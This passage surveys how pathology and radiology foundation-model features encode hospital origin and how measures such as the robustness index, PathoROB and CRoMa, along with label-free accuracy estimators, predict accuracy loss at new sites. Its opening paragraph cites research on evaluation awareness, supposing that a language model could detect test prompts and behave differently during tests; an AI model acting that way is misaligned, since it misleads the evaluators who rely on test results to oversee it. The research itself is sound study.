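Safety tests of language models also involve two domains, the prompts developers write and the prompts real users send, and developers hope that results on the first will hold for the second. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal features of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that the probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts. A model with such features could use them to behave differently during a test, in which case good results would be weak evidence about its behaviour in use. The probe's success doesn't show that the model does this. The two sets of prompts may also differ in format or topic, much as web photographs differ in size, and the probe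 may detect only that. A developer can reduce this problem by matching the prompts for format and topic, but still has to check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Present in the features, but not always used

Features can identify the source accurately even if the classifier for the actual task doesn't use that information. Howard and colleagues predicted many outcomes from the same archive. Keeping each hospital's slides together, in either the training or the test set, reduced the prediction of ancestry in breast cancer to chance but made no difference to the prediction of HER2, a protein that guides treatment. The breast cancer slides identified the hospital equally well in both cases, but the prediction of ancestry depended on that information more.

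Accuracy near 100% also makes it hard to tell a mild problem from a severe one. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to identify the source of X-rays from the same four public datasets that Dack and Dai used. Its overall F1 score was 0.993. They also trained disease classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the others. A ResNet-101 network trained on the NIH dataset had an average AUROC of 0.913 on new NIH images and 0.895 on the Spanish dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, it scored 0.506, which is no better than guessing. Yet the source classifier recognised at least 99.9% of the images from both the Spanish and Boston datasets.

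Some of that loss may come from errors in the disease labels, which the source classifier doesn't use. Software extracted most of these labels from radiology reports. When two radiologists each checked 120 MIMIC-CXR images, one agreed with only 52% of the labels and the other with 59%. To find out whether the disease classifier relies on the source, a developer has to test its predictions, for example by holding out whole hospitals or by making the disease equally common at each training hospital.

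## How can one tell whether site or subject matter dominates the features?

A domain classifier's accuracy shows whether the features contain information about the hospital, but not how strongly the hospital shapes them compared with the disease. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, measured this accuracy on 20,400 lymph-node patches from Camelyon. The patches were split evenly between two hospitals, and half of each hospital's patches contained tumour. They predicted each patch's hospital and, separately, whether it was tumour by a vote among its 11 nearest neighbours. Across 20 pathology encoders, the balanced accuracy was 0.91–1.00 for the hospital and 0.93–0.99 for tumour.

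A classifier's accuracy stops rising once two groups no longer overlap, however far apart they are. Suppose an encoder has only two features. One differs by 10 between tumour and normal patches, and the other differs by 1 between hospitals A and B. In a second encoder, tumour and normal patches differ by 1 and the hospitals by 10. If patches of the same tissue from the same hospital vary by no more than 0.1, a classifier can identify both the tissue and the hospital without error with either encoder.

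The difference between the encoders matters when the training data contain a shortcut. Suppose all the labelled tumour patches come from site A, all the normal ones come from site B, and the classifier must label a new tumour patch from B. The first encoder places the new patch about 1 away from the labelled tumour patches and 10 away from the normal ones, so a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly. The second encoder reverses these distances, so the classifier labels it normal. Researchers have therefore designed measures that directly compare the influence of the site with that of the biology.

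### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed the robustness index. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors and not on their lengths. They then added up over all patches:

R = (neighbours with the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same site)

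Suppose a patch has 6 neighbours that share its biology but come from another site, and 4 that come from its own site but have different biology. The ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. A value above 1 means that biology affects which patches are close together more than site does.

However, many near neighbours share both the biology and the site, so they count in both the numerator and the denominator. If the patch also has 40 of these, the ratio becomes 46/44, or about 1.05. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean either that the two influences are balanced or that nearly all the neighbours share both biology and site.

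The highest ratio one can expect also depends on the number of sites. If five sites contribute equally and the features ignore site completely, a fifth of the neighbours will still come from the same site by chance, so the ratio will be about 5. With only two sites, it will be about 2. De Jong and colleagues nevertheless describe ideal features as having an infinite ratio.

de Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which covered five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

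They also looked at how the site contributes to mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier gave a patch the wrong cancer type, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. They did this only for breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. One misleading neighbour in five should therefore share the patch's centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch.

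A linear classifier could in principle ignore the features that record the site, but logistic regression more often misclassified the patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers got wrong because of the site. This suggests that the site affects both methods, although patches that are hard to classify for other reasons could produce the same pattern.

### PathoROB

Kömen and colleagues, a team that includes de Jong, turned the ratio into a share from 0 to 1. It is the main score of their public benchmark, PathoROB, which they posted as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The calculation has four steps:

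1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each patch, leaving out patches from the same slide.
2. Keep only the informative neighbours. These are cross-site matches, which have the same biology but come from another site, and same-site distractors, which have different biology but come from the same site.
3. Add up each kind over all patches.
4. Divide the number of cross-site matches by the total of both kinds.

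In the example, the index is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, and the 40 neighbours that share both biology and site do not affect it. A value of 1 means every informative neighbour is a cross-site match, and 0 means every one is a same-site distractor.

To choose k, Kömen and colleagues first find the value that gives each encoder the best nearest-neighbour accuracy for the biological class. They then use the median of these values for all encoders.

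The index equals 0.5 by chance only when each patch has as many possible matches as distractors. Grisi and colleagues used prostate biopsies in six grade groups from two hospitals, with 250 biopsies for each combination of grade and hospital. Each biopsy has 250 possible cross-site matches but 1,250 possible same-site distractors, so random features would score about 0.17. They made the numbers equal by comparing two grades at a time, which gives 15 balanced comparisons.

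PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. Its four datasets are:

- **Camelyon:** tumour and normal lymph-node tissue from two centres.
- **TCGA 4×4:** four cancer types from four centres.
- **TCGA 2×2:** 94 small sets, each with two cancer types from two centres.
- **Tolkach-ESCA:** six types of oesophageal tissue from three sources.

Kömen and colleagues found what they call robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, cite index values of 0.463 to 0.877 from the preprint, and a correlation of 0.69 between an encoder's robustness and the size of its training data. BIFOLD reports that the best results came from larger models with more diverse training data, and from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Fine-tuning has also raised the index for existing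 encoders. It rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average for ten encoders in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), and to between 0.84 and 0.91 for seven in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

PathoROB also tests encoders on the tasks they are used for: classifying patches and whole slides, finding similar cases, and clustering. In the published version, Kömen and colleagues conclude that features with low robustness can cause major diagnostic errors. More robust encoders and later corrections to the features made such errors less likely but didn't eliminate them.

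### CRoMa, a margin for each patch

Grisi and colleagues make three criticisms of the index. It counts neighbours regardless of how close they are. It gives one number for the whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches with much worse results. It also leaves out every patch that has no informative neighbour among its k nearest.

On Camelyon, the index leaves out most of the data. With k = 11, only 10–46% of patches have an informative neighbour, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores can describe different patches. Coverage is low because k is chosen for tumour accuracy. A small neighbourhood gives the best accuracy because its members mostly share both the patch's tissue and its hospital, but the index excludes those neighbours. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149.

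Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. For each patch, it is

CRoMa = (d_distractor − d_match) / (d_distractor + d_match)

where d_distractor is the average cosine distance to the five nearest same-site distractors and d_match is the average to the five nearest cross-site matches. If these are 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. Swapping the two distances gives −0.2. A positive margin means that biology dominates around that patch, and a negative one means that the site does. Doubling every distance changes nothing, so an encoder gains no advantage from spreading its features more widely.

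The table gives the lowest and highest results that Grisi and colleagues found among the 20 encoders.

| Dataset | Robustness index | Patches that count towards the index | Median CRoMa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon | 0.01 to 0.84 | 10–46% | −0.44 to 0.20 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 0.46 to 0.90 | 99–100% | −0.01 to 0.40 |
| TCGA 2×2 | 0.51 to 0.86 | 79–99% | 0.01 to 0.42 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.62 to 0.96 | 67–100% | 0.11 to 0.58 |

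The missing patches are therefore mainly a problem on Camelyon. Even there, CRoMa and the index rank the encoders similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Grisi and colleagues also tested the first criticism by giving closer neighbours more weight in the index. No encoder's score on Camelyon moved by more than 0.07, and the ranking barely changed.

The two measures can still give conflicting results for a single encoder. PRISM, which computes one feature vector for a whole slide, had an index of 0.28 on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, so the site appears to dominate. Its median CRoMa was 0.26, which suggests that biology dominates. The index used only 10% of the slides, while CRoMa used all of them.

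Encoders with the same median margin can also differ in how many individual patches have low margins. Virchow2 and CONCH both have a median of 0.20 on Camelyon, the highest of the 20 encoders, but the margin is zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 23% with CONCH. With Hibou-L, at the other end of the range, the share is 99%. The lowest 10% of margins had a negative average for every encoder on every dataset.

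An encoder can also benefit from having seen similar data in training. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA slides, came seventh on Camelyon but first on TCGA 4×4, with a median of 0.40 against 0.16 for the next encoder. To see how much its training data had helped, Grisi and colleagues compared patches from TCGA with patches from other sources in a larger version of Tolkach-ESCA. The distance ratio d_distractor/d_match was 2.5 times as high on the TCGA patches for Midnight-12k, and 1.2 to 1.5 times as high for the other pathology encoders. Midnight-12k still came first on the patches from other sources, so training on TCGA explains only part of its lead.

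Some newer encoders do better. Mascaret, a fine-tuned version of Midnight-12k, ranks first among the 25 pathology encoders listed on the page for *croma*, the software that accompanies the paper. Its median is lower than Midnight-12k's on TCGA 4×4 (0.27 against 0.40) and on Tolkach-ESCA (0.51 against 0.58), but its worst patches score higher on all three datasets. On Tolkach-ESCA, its worst tenth of patches averages 0.01.

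### The induced-shortcut test

A measure of the features is useful only if it predicts something about the classifiers that use them. Grisi and colleagues tested this with a procedure from PathoROB that builds a shortcut into the training data on purpose:

1. Choose labelled training patches so that tissue and site are unrelated, and train a linear probe on the frozen features to predict the tissue.
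2. Repeat with training sets in which tissue and site are more and more closely related. The size of the training set stays the same, as do the total numbers from each class and each site.
3. Test every probe on balanced patches from the training sites, and on patches from sites that supplied no training data.
4. Measure how much accuracy falls as the relationship in the training data gets stronger.

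Cramér's V measures how strongly site and subject matter are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for complete dependence. If hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of patches, V is 0.5 when 75% of A's patches and 25% of B's are tumour, and 1 when all of A's are tumour and all of B's are normal.

PathoROB expresses the loss as a share of the starting accuracy, so a probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.792 and one that falls from 0.60 to 0.50 both lose about 17%. But in a task with two classes, the second probe now does no better than chance, while the first is still useful. Grisi and colleagues therefore divide the loss by how far the starting accuracy was above chance, which gives 35% for the first probe and 100% for the second. They then average the result over all values of V.

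The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and how well the probes kept their accuracy, across the 20 encoders.

| Dataset | CRoMa, training sites | Index, training sites | CRoMa, unseen sites | Index, unseen sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

This is good evidence that both measures identify encoders whose features make shortcuts easy to learn. CRoMa has a small advantage at the training sites but not at the unseen ones. The 20 encoders aren't fully independent observations, because some derive from others. H0-mini, for example, was trained to imitate H-optimus-0.

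The correlations for unseen sites use the accuracy each probe loses at those sites when its training data contains a shortcut, compared with training on balanced data. A probe that is already poor at a new hospital after balanced training therefore shows no loss if the shortcut makes it no worse. The test doesn't measure the drop in performance between the training hospitals and the new one.

### Comparison with plain readability

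Grisi and colleagues also found that the simple measure they started from, the accuracy with which neighbours identify the hospital, ranks encoders almost as well. On Camelyon, this accuracy has a Spearman correlation of −0.94 with median CRoMa and −0.95 with the index, even though its values all lie between 0.91 and 1.00. It would therefore probably predict the shortcut losses on that dataset nearly as well.

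The agreement is weaker on the other datasets, where the site is harder to identify and the accuracies are more spread out. The values that Grisi and colleagues list for each encoder give a correlation between site-identification accuracy and median CRoMa of about −0.75 on TCGA 4×4 and −0.86 on Tolkach-ESCA. For example, GenBio-PathFM has the second-highest CRoMa on TCGA 4×4, but the site can be identified more accurately from its features than from those of 11 other encoders.

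The type of classifier probably matters too. A vote among neighbours gets the hospital wrong when many of the nearest patches come from the other hospital, and in a hospital-balanced dataset these are mostly cross-site matches. The vote therefore measures something close to what the index measures. A linear classifier can detect a small but consistent difference between hospitals that hardly affects which patches are neighbours.

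The results of de Jong and colleagues fit this explanation. Using half of the feature vector, logistic regression identified the centre from Virchow2's features with 95.7% accuracy. This accuracy was higher than for Virchow, Hibou-B, H-optimus-0 and Prov-GigaPath, although Virchow2 had the best robustness index of all. A linear domain classifier may therefore rank encoders differently from the index.

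CRoMa's main addition to readability is a margin for each patch. A developer could use these margins to check whether the patches with negative values come mostly from one tissue type or patient group. Grisi and colleagues suggest this use but haven't yet demonstrated it.

### Results from other benchmarks

The silhouette scores that Meseguer and colleagues calculated for skin-cancer slides, described earlier, agreed closely with the ratio of de Jong and colleagues. KEEP had the lowest silhouette score by hospital and the highest ratio, 0.84, which is still below 1.

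Meseguer and colleagues then trained two kinds of classifier to distinguish six types of skin tumour. Encoders whose features separated less by hospital tended to give better accuracy, but the relationship was weak. The silhouette accounted for 35% of the variation in accuracy between encoders when the classifier learned which patches matter most, and 43% when it compared each slide with the average of each class.

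Much of this comes from a single encoder, PLIP, which learned from images posted on Twitter and had both the highest silhouette and the lowest accuracy. Without PLIP, the study's figures give only about 9% and 26%. Virchow2 was the most accurate encoder with both classifiers but had only the fourth-lowest silhouette. The study also used ordinary cross-validation on slides from both hospitals, so its accuracies are weak evidence of performance at a hospital outside the training data.

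Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, applied the induced-shortcut test to whole slides instead of patches. They used six encoders and four datasets, each with two hospitals or centres, and averaged the balanced accuracy over increasing values of V. The results largely agree with the index. The vision-language encoders CONCH and KEEP had the highest index values and the highest average accuracies, at 85% and 76% with the simpler of two methods for combining patches. Kaiko had the lowest index and the lowest accuracy, at 67%.

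KEEP was an exception on CAMELYON16, where its accuracy with the same method was only 55%, the lowest of the six encoders and close to chance. This could mean that KEEP relied heavily on the shortcut, but an encoder that detects metastases poorly even without a shortcut would also score badly.

Ebbert and Della Corte provide a clearer counterexample, though from a very small sample. They used nine prostate biopsy slides from nine patients at one hospital, so the confounder was the slide. They trained a classifier to label patches as benign or as one of three grades of cancer, then compared its accuracy on patches from slides it had trained on with its accuracy on a slide it had not seen.

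HistoEncoder, the only one of the seven encoders trained specifically on prostate tissue, had the features that best identified the slide. A classifier using them could name the slide for 90% of patches, compared with 11% by guessing. Yet HistoEncoder also had the highest accuracy on unseen slides, at 60%, and the smallest gap between seen and unseen slides. With Virchow2's features, the classifier named the slide less often, for 81% of patches, but Virchow2's accuracy on unseen slides was only 47%, tied for the lowest. One encoder's features can contain more information than another's about both the biology and its source, and the biological information may matter more for accuracy. With nine slides, however, one unusual patient could change the ranking.

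In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) measured robustness by altering images in 11 ways, including blur, compression and different staining, and searching for the most harmful version of each change at a given strength. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the four most robust of their 12 pathology encoders. But Grisi and colleagues recorded a robustness index of only 0.02 for it on Camelyon, one of the lowest in their study.

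The two results don't have to conflict. Yajnik and colleagues measured whether a linear probe still recognises tumours after the image changes, and a shift parallel to the probe's boundary wouldn't affect its predictions. The index measures which patches are close together, whether or not a probe uses the direction that separates the sites. Artificial changes may also differ from the differences between real hospitals.

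In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar patches by their features and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. The results matched the index more closely than in the first test. Compared with a random split, Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-optimus encoders lost about 0.07 in AUROC on average, while smaller encoders such as Phikon and Hibou lost more, up to 0.36.

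### Site labels

Both the index and CRoMa require the site and biological class of every patch, and the same classes must appear at more than one site. If one hospital supplied all the tumour patches and another all the normal ones, there would be no cross-site matches and no same-site distractors to compare. Public archives often come close to this because diagnoses and outcomes vary by hospital, as Howard and colleagues found. PathoROB therefore uses balanced subsets. A silhouette score by hospital needs only the site labels, but it can't show whether the site outweighs the biology.

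A label such as "hospital A" also combines the effects of the scanner, the stain and the laboratory's tissue preparation. If hospital A replaced its scanner halfway through, patches from both machines would share a label, and neither measure would show whether the features group the patches by scanner. Grisi and colleagues note that CRoMa can't find a confounder that nobody has recorded. They tested it only with the medical centre as the confounder, although the same calculation works for any labelled factor.

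The developer in the running example can calculate both measures from the labelled slides of hospitals A and B, before receiving anything from C, and use them to choose between encoders. But like any results from the source sites alone, they may not hold at C. The developer can't include an unlabelled batch from C, because without tissue labels its matches can't be told from its distractors.

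## Do feature distances predict lost accuracy on general image benchmarks?

The distance between source and target features predicts lost accuracy well when researchers create the target images by editing source images, but much less accurately when the target images come from elsewhere. Most of this research uses everyday photographs because researchers can test one network on dozens of labelled datasets, while few medical collections cover that many hospitals. Researchers predict the network's accuracy on each dataset without using the labels, then check the prediction against them.

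### Edited copies of one dataset

Deng and Zheng wanted many datasets that looked different but contained the same classes. Few existed, so they made their own. They trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise 12 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, in photographs from the COCO collection. They then made 1,600 altered versions of a separate set of COCO photographs. In each version, they pasted the objects onto new backgrounds and applied three of six edits, such as rotation or a change in brightness. The objects kept their labels, so they could easily calculate the network's accuracy on every version.

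Accuracy and Fréchet distance from the training data had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91. A similar experiment with handwritten digits gave almost the same correlation. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to the results on the altered versions and used it to predict accuracy on five existing datasets. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance and the means and covariances of the features.

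| Dataset | True accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line | Predicted by the neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line predicted accuracies about 14 percentage points too low for both USPS and Caltech. Caltech's photographs mostly show one clear object against a simple background. COCO's photographs are busier, so the distance between the two is large, but simple pictures are easier to classify. The line predicts low accuracy whenever the distance is large. The neural network came closer, probably because it also used information about how the features had changed, not only by how much.

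### From corrupted images to natural ones

Guillory and colleagues tested whether a relationship learned from edited images still holds for natural ones. For each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they fitted a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from a distance. They fitted the lines to data from ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, fog, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They then tested the lines on types of corruption they had left out and on six natural datasets. Three of these datasets were attempts to collect ImageNet again in the same way, and the others contained video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

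Their own method, the difference of confidences (DoC), uses the network's outputs instead of its features. A network's confidence in an image is the highest probability that it gives to any class. The method averages this over each dataset and subtracts:

DoC = average confidence on source − average confidence on target

Suppose the tumour classifier is 92% accurate on new patches from hospitals A and B, with an average confidence of 0.97. On hospital C's patches its average confidence is 0.90, so the DoC is 0.07 and the simplest estimate of its accuracy there is 92 − 7 = 85%. Using the average confidence directly would give 90%, which is probably too high because modern networks tend to be overconfident. The subtraction cancels the overconfidence if it is equally large on both sets of patches. In the main version of the method, Guillory and colleagues fitted a line to convert the DoC into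 a loss of accuracy.

The table gives the average error of each prediction, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Prediction based on | New types of corruption | Natural datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming no loss | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 |
| Domain classifier's AUROC | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| MMD, linear kernel | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Average confidence, no fitting | 7.5 | about 9 |
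| DoC, no fitting | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| DoC, fitted | 3.9 | 5.0 |

On new types of corruption, the Fréchet distance predicted lost accuracy as well as DoC did. On the natural datasets, its error tripled, while DoC's rose by only about a point. The domain classifier did worst. Predictions from its AUROC were not significantly better than assuming no loss, and predictions from the proxy A-distance had a larger error than that assumption.

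Domain classifiers' scores still correlated with the loss of accuracy more strongly than the Fréchet distance or MMD did over all the networks and natural datasets. Guillory and colleagues explain that the fitted lines had overfitted to the corruptions, so they gave the wrong loss for natural photographs with the same separability. When they fitted the lines to blur and a few other corruptions instead, the AUROC's error on natural datasets fell from 20.7 to 13.3 points. A developer who simulated scanner changes to estimate how much accuracy is lost at a given separability could run into the same problem at a real hospital.

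The Fréchet distance and MMD correlated weakly with lost accuracy because both depend on the size of a network's features, which differs between networks. They were considerably more informative for a single network, ResNet-18.

Confidence has an advantage over feature distance because it doesn't change when features shift parallel to the tumour boundary, which is harmless. But it can miss a harmful shift. With two classes, scores of 2 and −2 both give 88% confidence, but in opposite answers. If C's stain lowers every tumour patch's score from 2 to −2, the classifier mislabels all of them with the same 88% confidence as before.

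Real photographs can produce the same failure. ImageNet-A contains natural images that researchers selected because a classifier had misclassified them. Accuracy on it was 87 points lower on average. When the lines were fitted to corrupted images, the DoC prediction was off by 39 points and the Fréchet prediction by 71.

### Equal distances and unequal accuracy

Xie and colleagues found that even among corrupted images, test sets at nearly the same feature distance from the training data can differ widely in accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on corrupted versions. The two test sets mentioned earlier, with accuracies of 61% and 47%, had Fréchet distances of 223.4 and 224.0 from the training data. MMD had the same problem, with values of 87.6 and 88.4 for test sets with accuracies of 67% and 48%.

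They proposed measuring how far apart the predicted classes are within the target data. The dispersion score takes four steps:

1. Group the target images by the class that the network predicts for them.
2. Find the average feature vector μ_j of each group, and the average μ of all the images.
3. Square the distance from each μ_j to μ, multiply it by the number of images m_j in the group, and add up the results.
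4. Divide by the number of classes k minus one, and take the logarithm.

S = log(Σ m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1))

Suppose the classifier labels 50 of C's patches tumour and 50 normal, and each group's average is 2 units from the overall average. The sum is 50 × 4 + 50 × 4 = 400, and its logarithm is 6.0. If blur reduces each group's average distance from the overall average to 1 unit, the score falls to 4.6.

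The score needs no source data, but converting it into an accuracy requires a line fitted to labelled test sets. It rises with the number of images, so the test sets should be the same size. It also can't detect when a network separates the classes cleanly but mislabels them. Xie and colleagues also measured how tightly each group clusters around its own average, but this had almost no relation to accuracy.

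In tests on corrupted versions of three image collections, a linear fit to the dispersion scores accounted for 96–97% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 85–87% for the Fréchet distance. The Fréchet distance ranked the test sets almost as well, with average Spearman correlations of 0.97–0.98 against 0.99 for the dispersion scores. But even when the ranking is nearly perfect, two test sets at the same Fréchet distance can differ in accuracy by 14 points.

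### The effect of severity

Corrupted datasets make feature distances look better at predicting lost accuracy than they are, because the severity of the corruption controls both the distance and the damage to the image. For example, more noise moves the features further from the training data and also hides more of the object.

Suppose a researcher applies blur and a colour change at five levels of severity each. Both move the features by 1 unit per level, but blur lowers accuracy by 10 points per level and the colour change by 7. At level 5, the two test sets are equally far from the training data, but blur has lowered accuracy by 50 points and the colour change by 35. Over all ten test sets, the Spearman correlation between distance and lost accuracy is still 0.94, because severity accounts for most of the variation. If the researcher had used only level 5, the distance would not have predicted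 which test set lost more accuracy.

Hospital C is more like one of those level-5 test sets. Its data has a single shift of an unknown kind, and the developer has no milder versions of that shift from which to estimate how much accuracy drops per unit of distance.

*Control+Shift* (2024) found that the accuracy lost at a given distance also depends on the network. The study generated versions of CIFAR-10 with shifts of adjustable size and measured each one's nearest-neighbour distance from the training data. Accuracy fell mostly linearly with distance, but the slope was smaller for networks trained on randomly altered copies of their images. Two classifiers at the same hospital could therefore need different conversions from distance to accuracy, even for a familiar kind of shift.

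Deng and Zheng's altered versions had no single severity setting, but they all contained the same objects. Natural datasets also differ in how easy their objects are to recognise, as Caltech shows.

### Thresholds, agreement and transport

Several other methods predict accuracy without target labels.

**Average thresholded confidence** predicts accuracy as the share of target images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using labelled source images that the classifier didn't train on, so that the share of those images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If the tumour classifier gets 920 of 1,000 such patches right, the threshold is the confidence that 920 of them exceed. If 80% of C's patches exceed the same threshold, the predicted accuracy at C is 80%.

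**Agreement** compares two or more networks trained for the same task. If they make different mistakes, they will agree more often where they are more accurate. One version takes many networks and fits a line relating how often pairs agree on source data to how often they agree on target data, then uses that line to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. The method fails when the networks make the same mistakes, for example because they all learned the same stain shortcut.

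**Confidence optimal transport** is a Wasserstein distance between labels instead of features. It measures how far the predicted class probabilities on target images have to move to match the true labels of the source images. Low confidence increases the distance, because a prediction of 60% tumour is further from the nearest true label than a prediction of 99%. A change in the mix of predicted classes also increases it. A thresholded version counts the images whose predictions have to move unusually far.

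### ODP-Bench

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 test datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The datasets include corrupted photographs, sketches, satellite images, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital, and two sets of written comments and reviews. For each dataset, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the true accuracies of at least 30 models.

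The benchmark tests whether a method can choose the best of several models for hospital C, not whether one model will do worse at C than at A. It also leaves out the Fréchet distance, MMD and proxy A-distance. Its only distances are the two transport methods, which compare labels, so its results don't directly show whether feature distances predict lost accuracy.

The table summarises the published correlations for seven of the methods.

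| Method | Average over 29 datasets | Datasets above 0.7 | Camelyon17 | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.68 | 19 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 20 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Thresholded transport | 0.59 | 18 | 0.67 | −0.85 |
| Dispersion score | 0.47 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Transport | 0.36 | 7 | 0.80 | −0.79 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.26 | 5 | −0.51 | −0.75 |

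Thresholded confidence and agreement did best overall, but both did badly on the two medical datasets. Only the dispersion score exceeded 0.7 on both. Two datasets are too few to show that this score suits medical images in general, and the CheXpert test involves a particular group of patients, women with disease, rather than a new hospital.

Accuracy on corrupted images was again among the easiest to predict. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7. The same nine also succeeded on NICO++, a set of natural photographs with changing backgrounds such as grass and water, so accuracy under natural shifts is not always hard to predict. Yu and colleagues suggest that these backgrounds alter the images but hardly change the relation between image and label.

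On three of the datasets, no method reached 0.7. Two of these, iWildCam and TerraInc, contain wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, a change quite similar to moving a classifier to a new hospital. The third is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the test uses only blond men. Networks tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence, because they have learned to infer hair colour from sex.

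The transport methods ranked the models for CelebA in almost exactly the reverse order, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.83. Every test image shows a blond man, so a perfect network would predict "blond" every time, and its predictions would differ greatly from the mix of labels in the source data. A worse network that wrongly labels some of the men "not blond" matches that mix better, so the transport methods give it a better score. Yu and colleagues note that these methods assume the label mix hardly changes.

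They also checked whether the failures could occur just because such a test group is narrow. On PACS, the set of image styles, they predicted accuracy on one category at a time. Thresholded confidence had correlations of 0.74–0.88, so a narrow group isn't enough to cause the failure, and the shortcut seems to be responsible.

### One model at many sites

The result for DoC looks surprisingly poor given Guillory and colleagues' findings. One reason may be that the two studies calculate the score differently. Yu and colleagues describe it as the difference in confidence alone, which estimates how much accuracy a model loses, not how accurate it is. A model that falls from 60% to 58% would then rank above one that falls from 95% to 85%, even though the second is still more accurate.

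*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu et al., 2025) subtracts the difference from the source accuracy before ranking the models. On ImageNet-R, the dataset of artistic renditions, this gave a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.34 in ODP-Bench. The two studies used different sets of models, so the subtraction may not explain the whole gap. The subtraction didn't help on Camelyon17, where the correlation was only 0.05 across 45 networks.

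Deng, Tu and colleagues also tested the question that matters more to the developer, which is how one model's accuracy varies from dataset to dataset. They compared 12 scores, mostly on corrupted images. A straight line through the thresholded-confidence scores accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy on average, and the figure for DoC was 87%. The nuclear norm, which members of the same team had proposed earlier, reached 98%. (Weijian Deng, who reported the −0.91 correlation with Liang Zheng in 2020, is the paper's first author and Zheng is its last. They now describe the relation between distance and accuracy as often inconsistent.)

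The nuclear norm is higher when a model's predictions are confident and cover all the classes. It is the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of class probabilities per image, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. For the tumour classifier, fully confident predictions score 1 if they are split evenly between tumour and normal, and 0.71 if they are all "normal". A 50% probability for every patch scores 0.5.

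This is useful if the classifier predicts the same class for every patch at C. But if only a tenth of C's patches contain tumour, even a perfect classifier scores only 0.89, so a change in the label mix can look like a loss of accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues found that the score became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable.

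Newer work has largely moved away from feature distances. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with nine others, none of which uses the Fréchet distance, MMD or a domain classifier. The method combines the deployed model's class probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, and estimates accuracy from how closely the deployed model agrees with the combination. Its average error was 6.5 percentage points, slightly better than the 6.7 of thresholded transport. The error was 7.3 when SigLIP, another general model, replaced CLIP.

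Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, accept that distances can be good indicators but object that they require access to source data for every new estimate, or an additional model to convert them into accuracy. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the classifier's confidence separately for each class, because a network trained on few tumour patches is likely to be underconfident about tumour and overconfident about normal tissue. In tests on natural and medical images, MOVAL had 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

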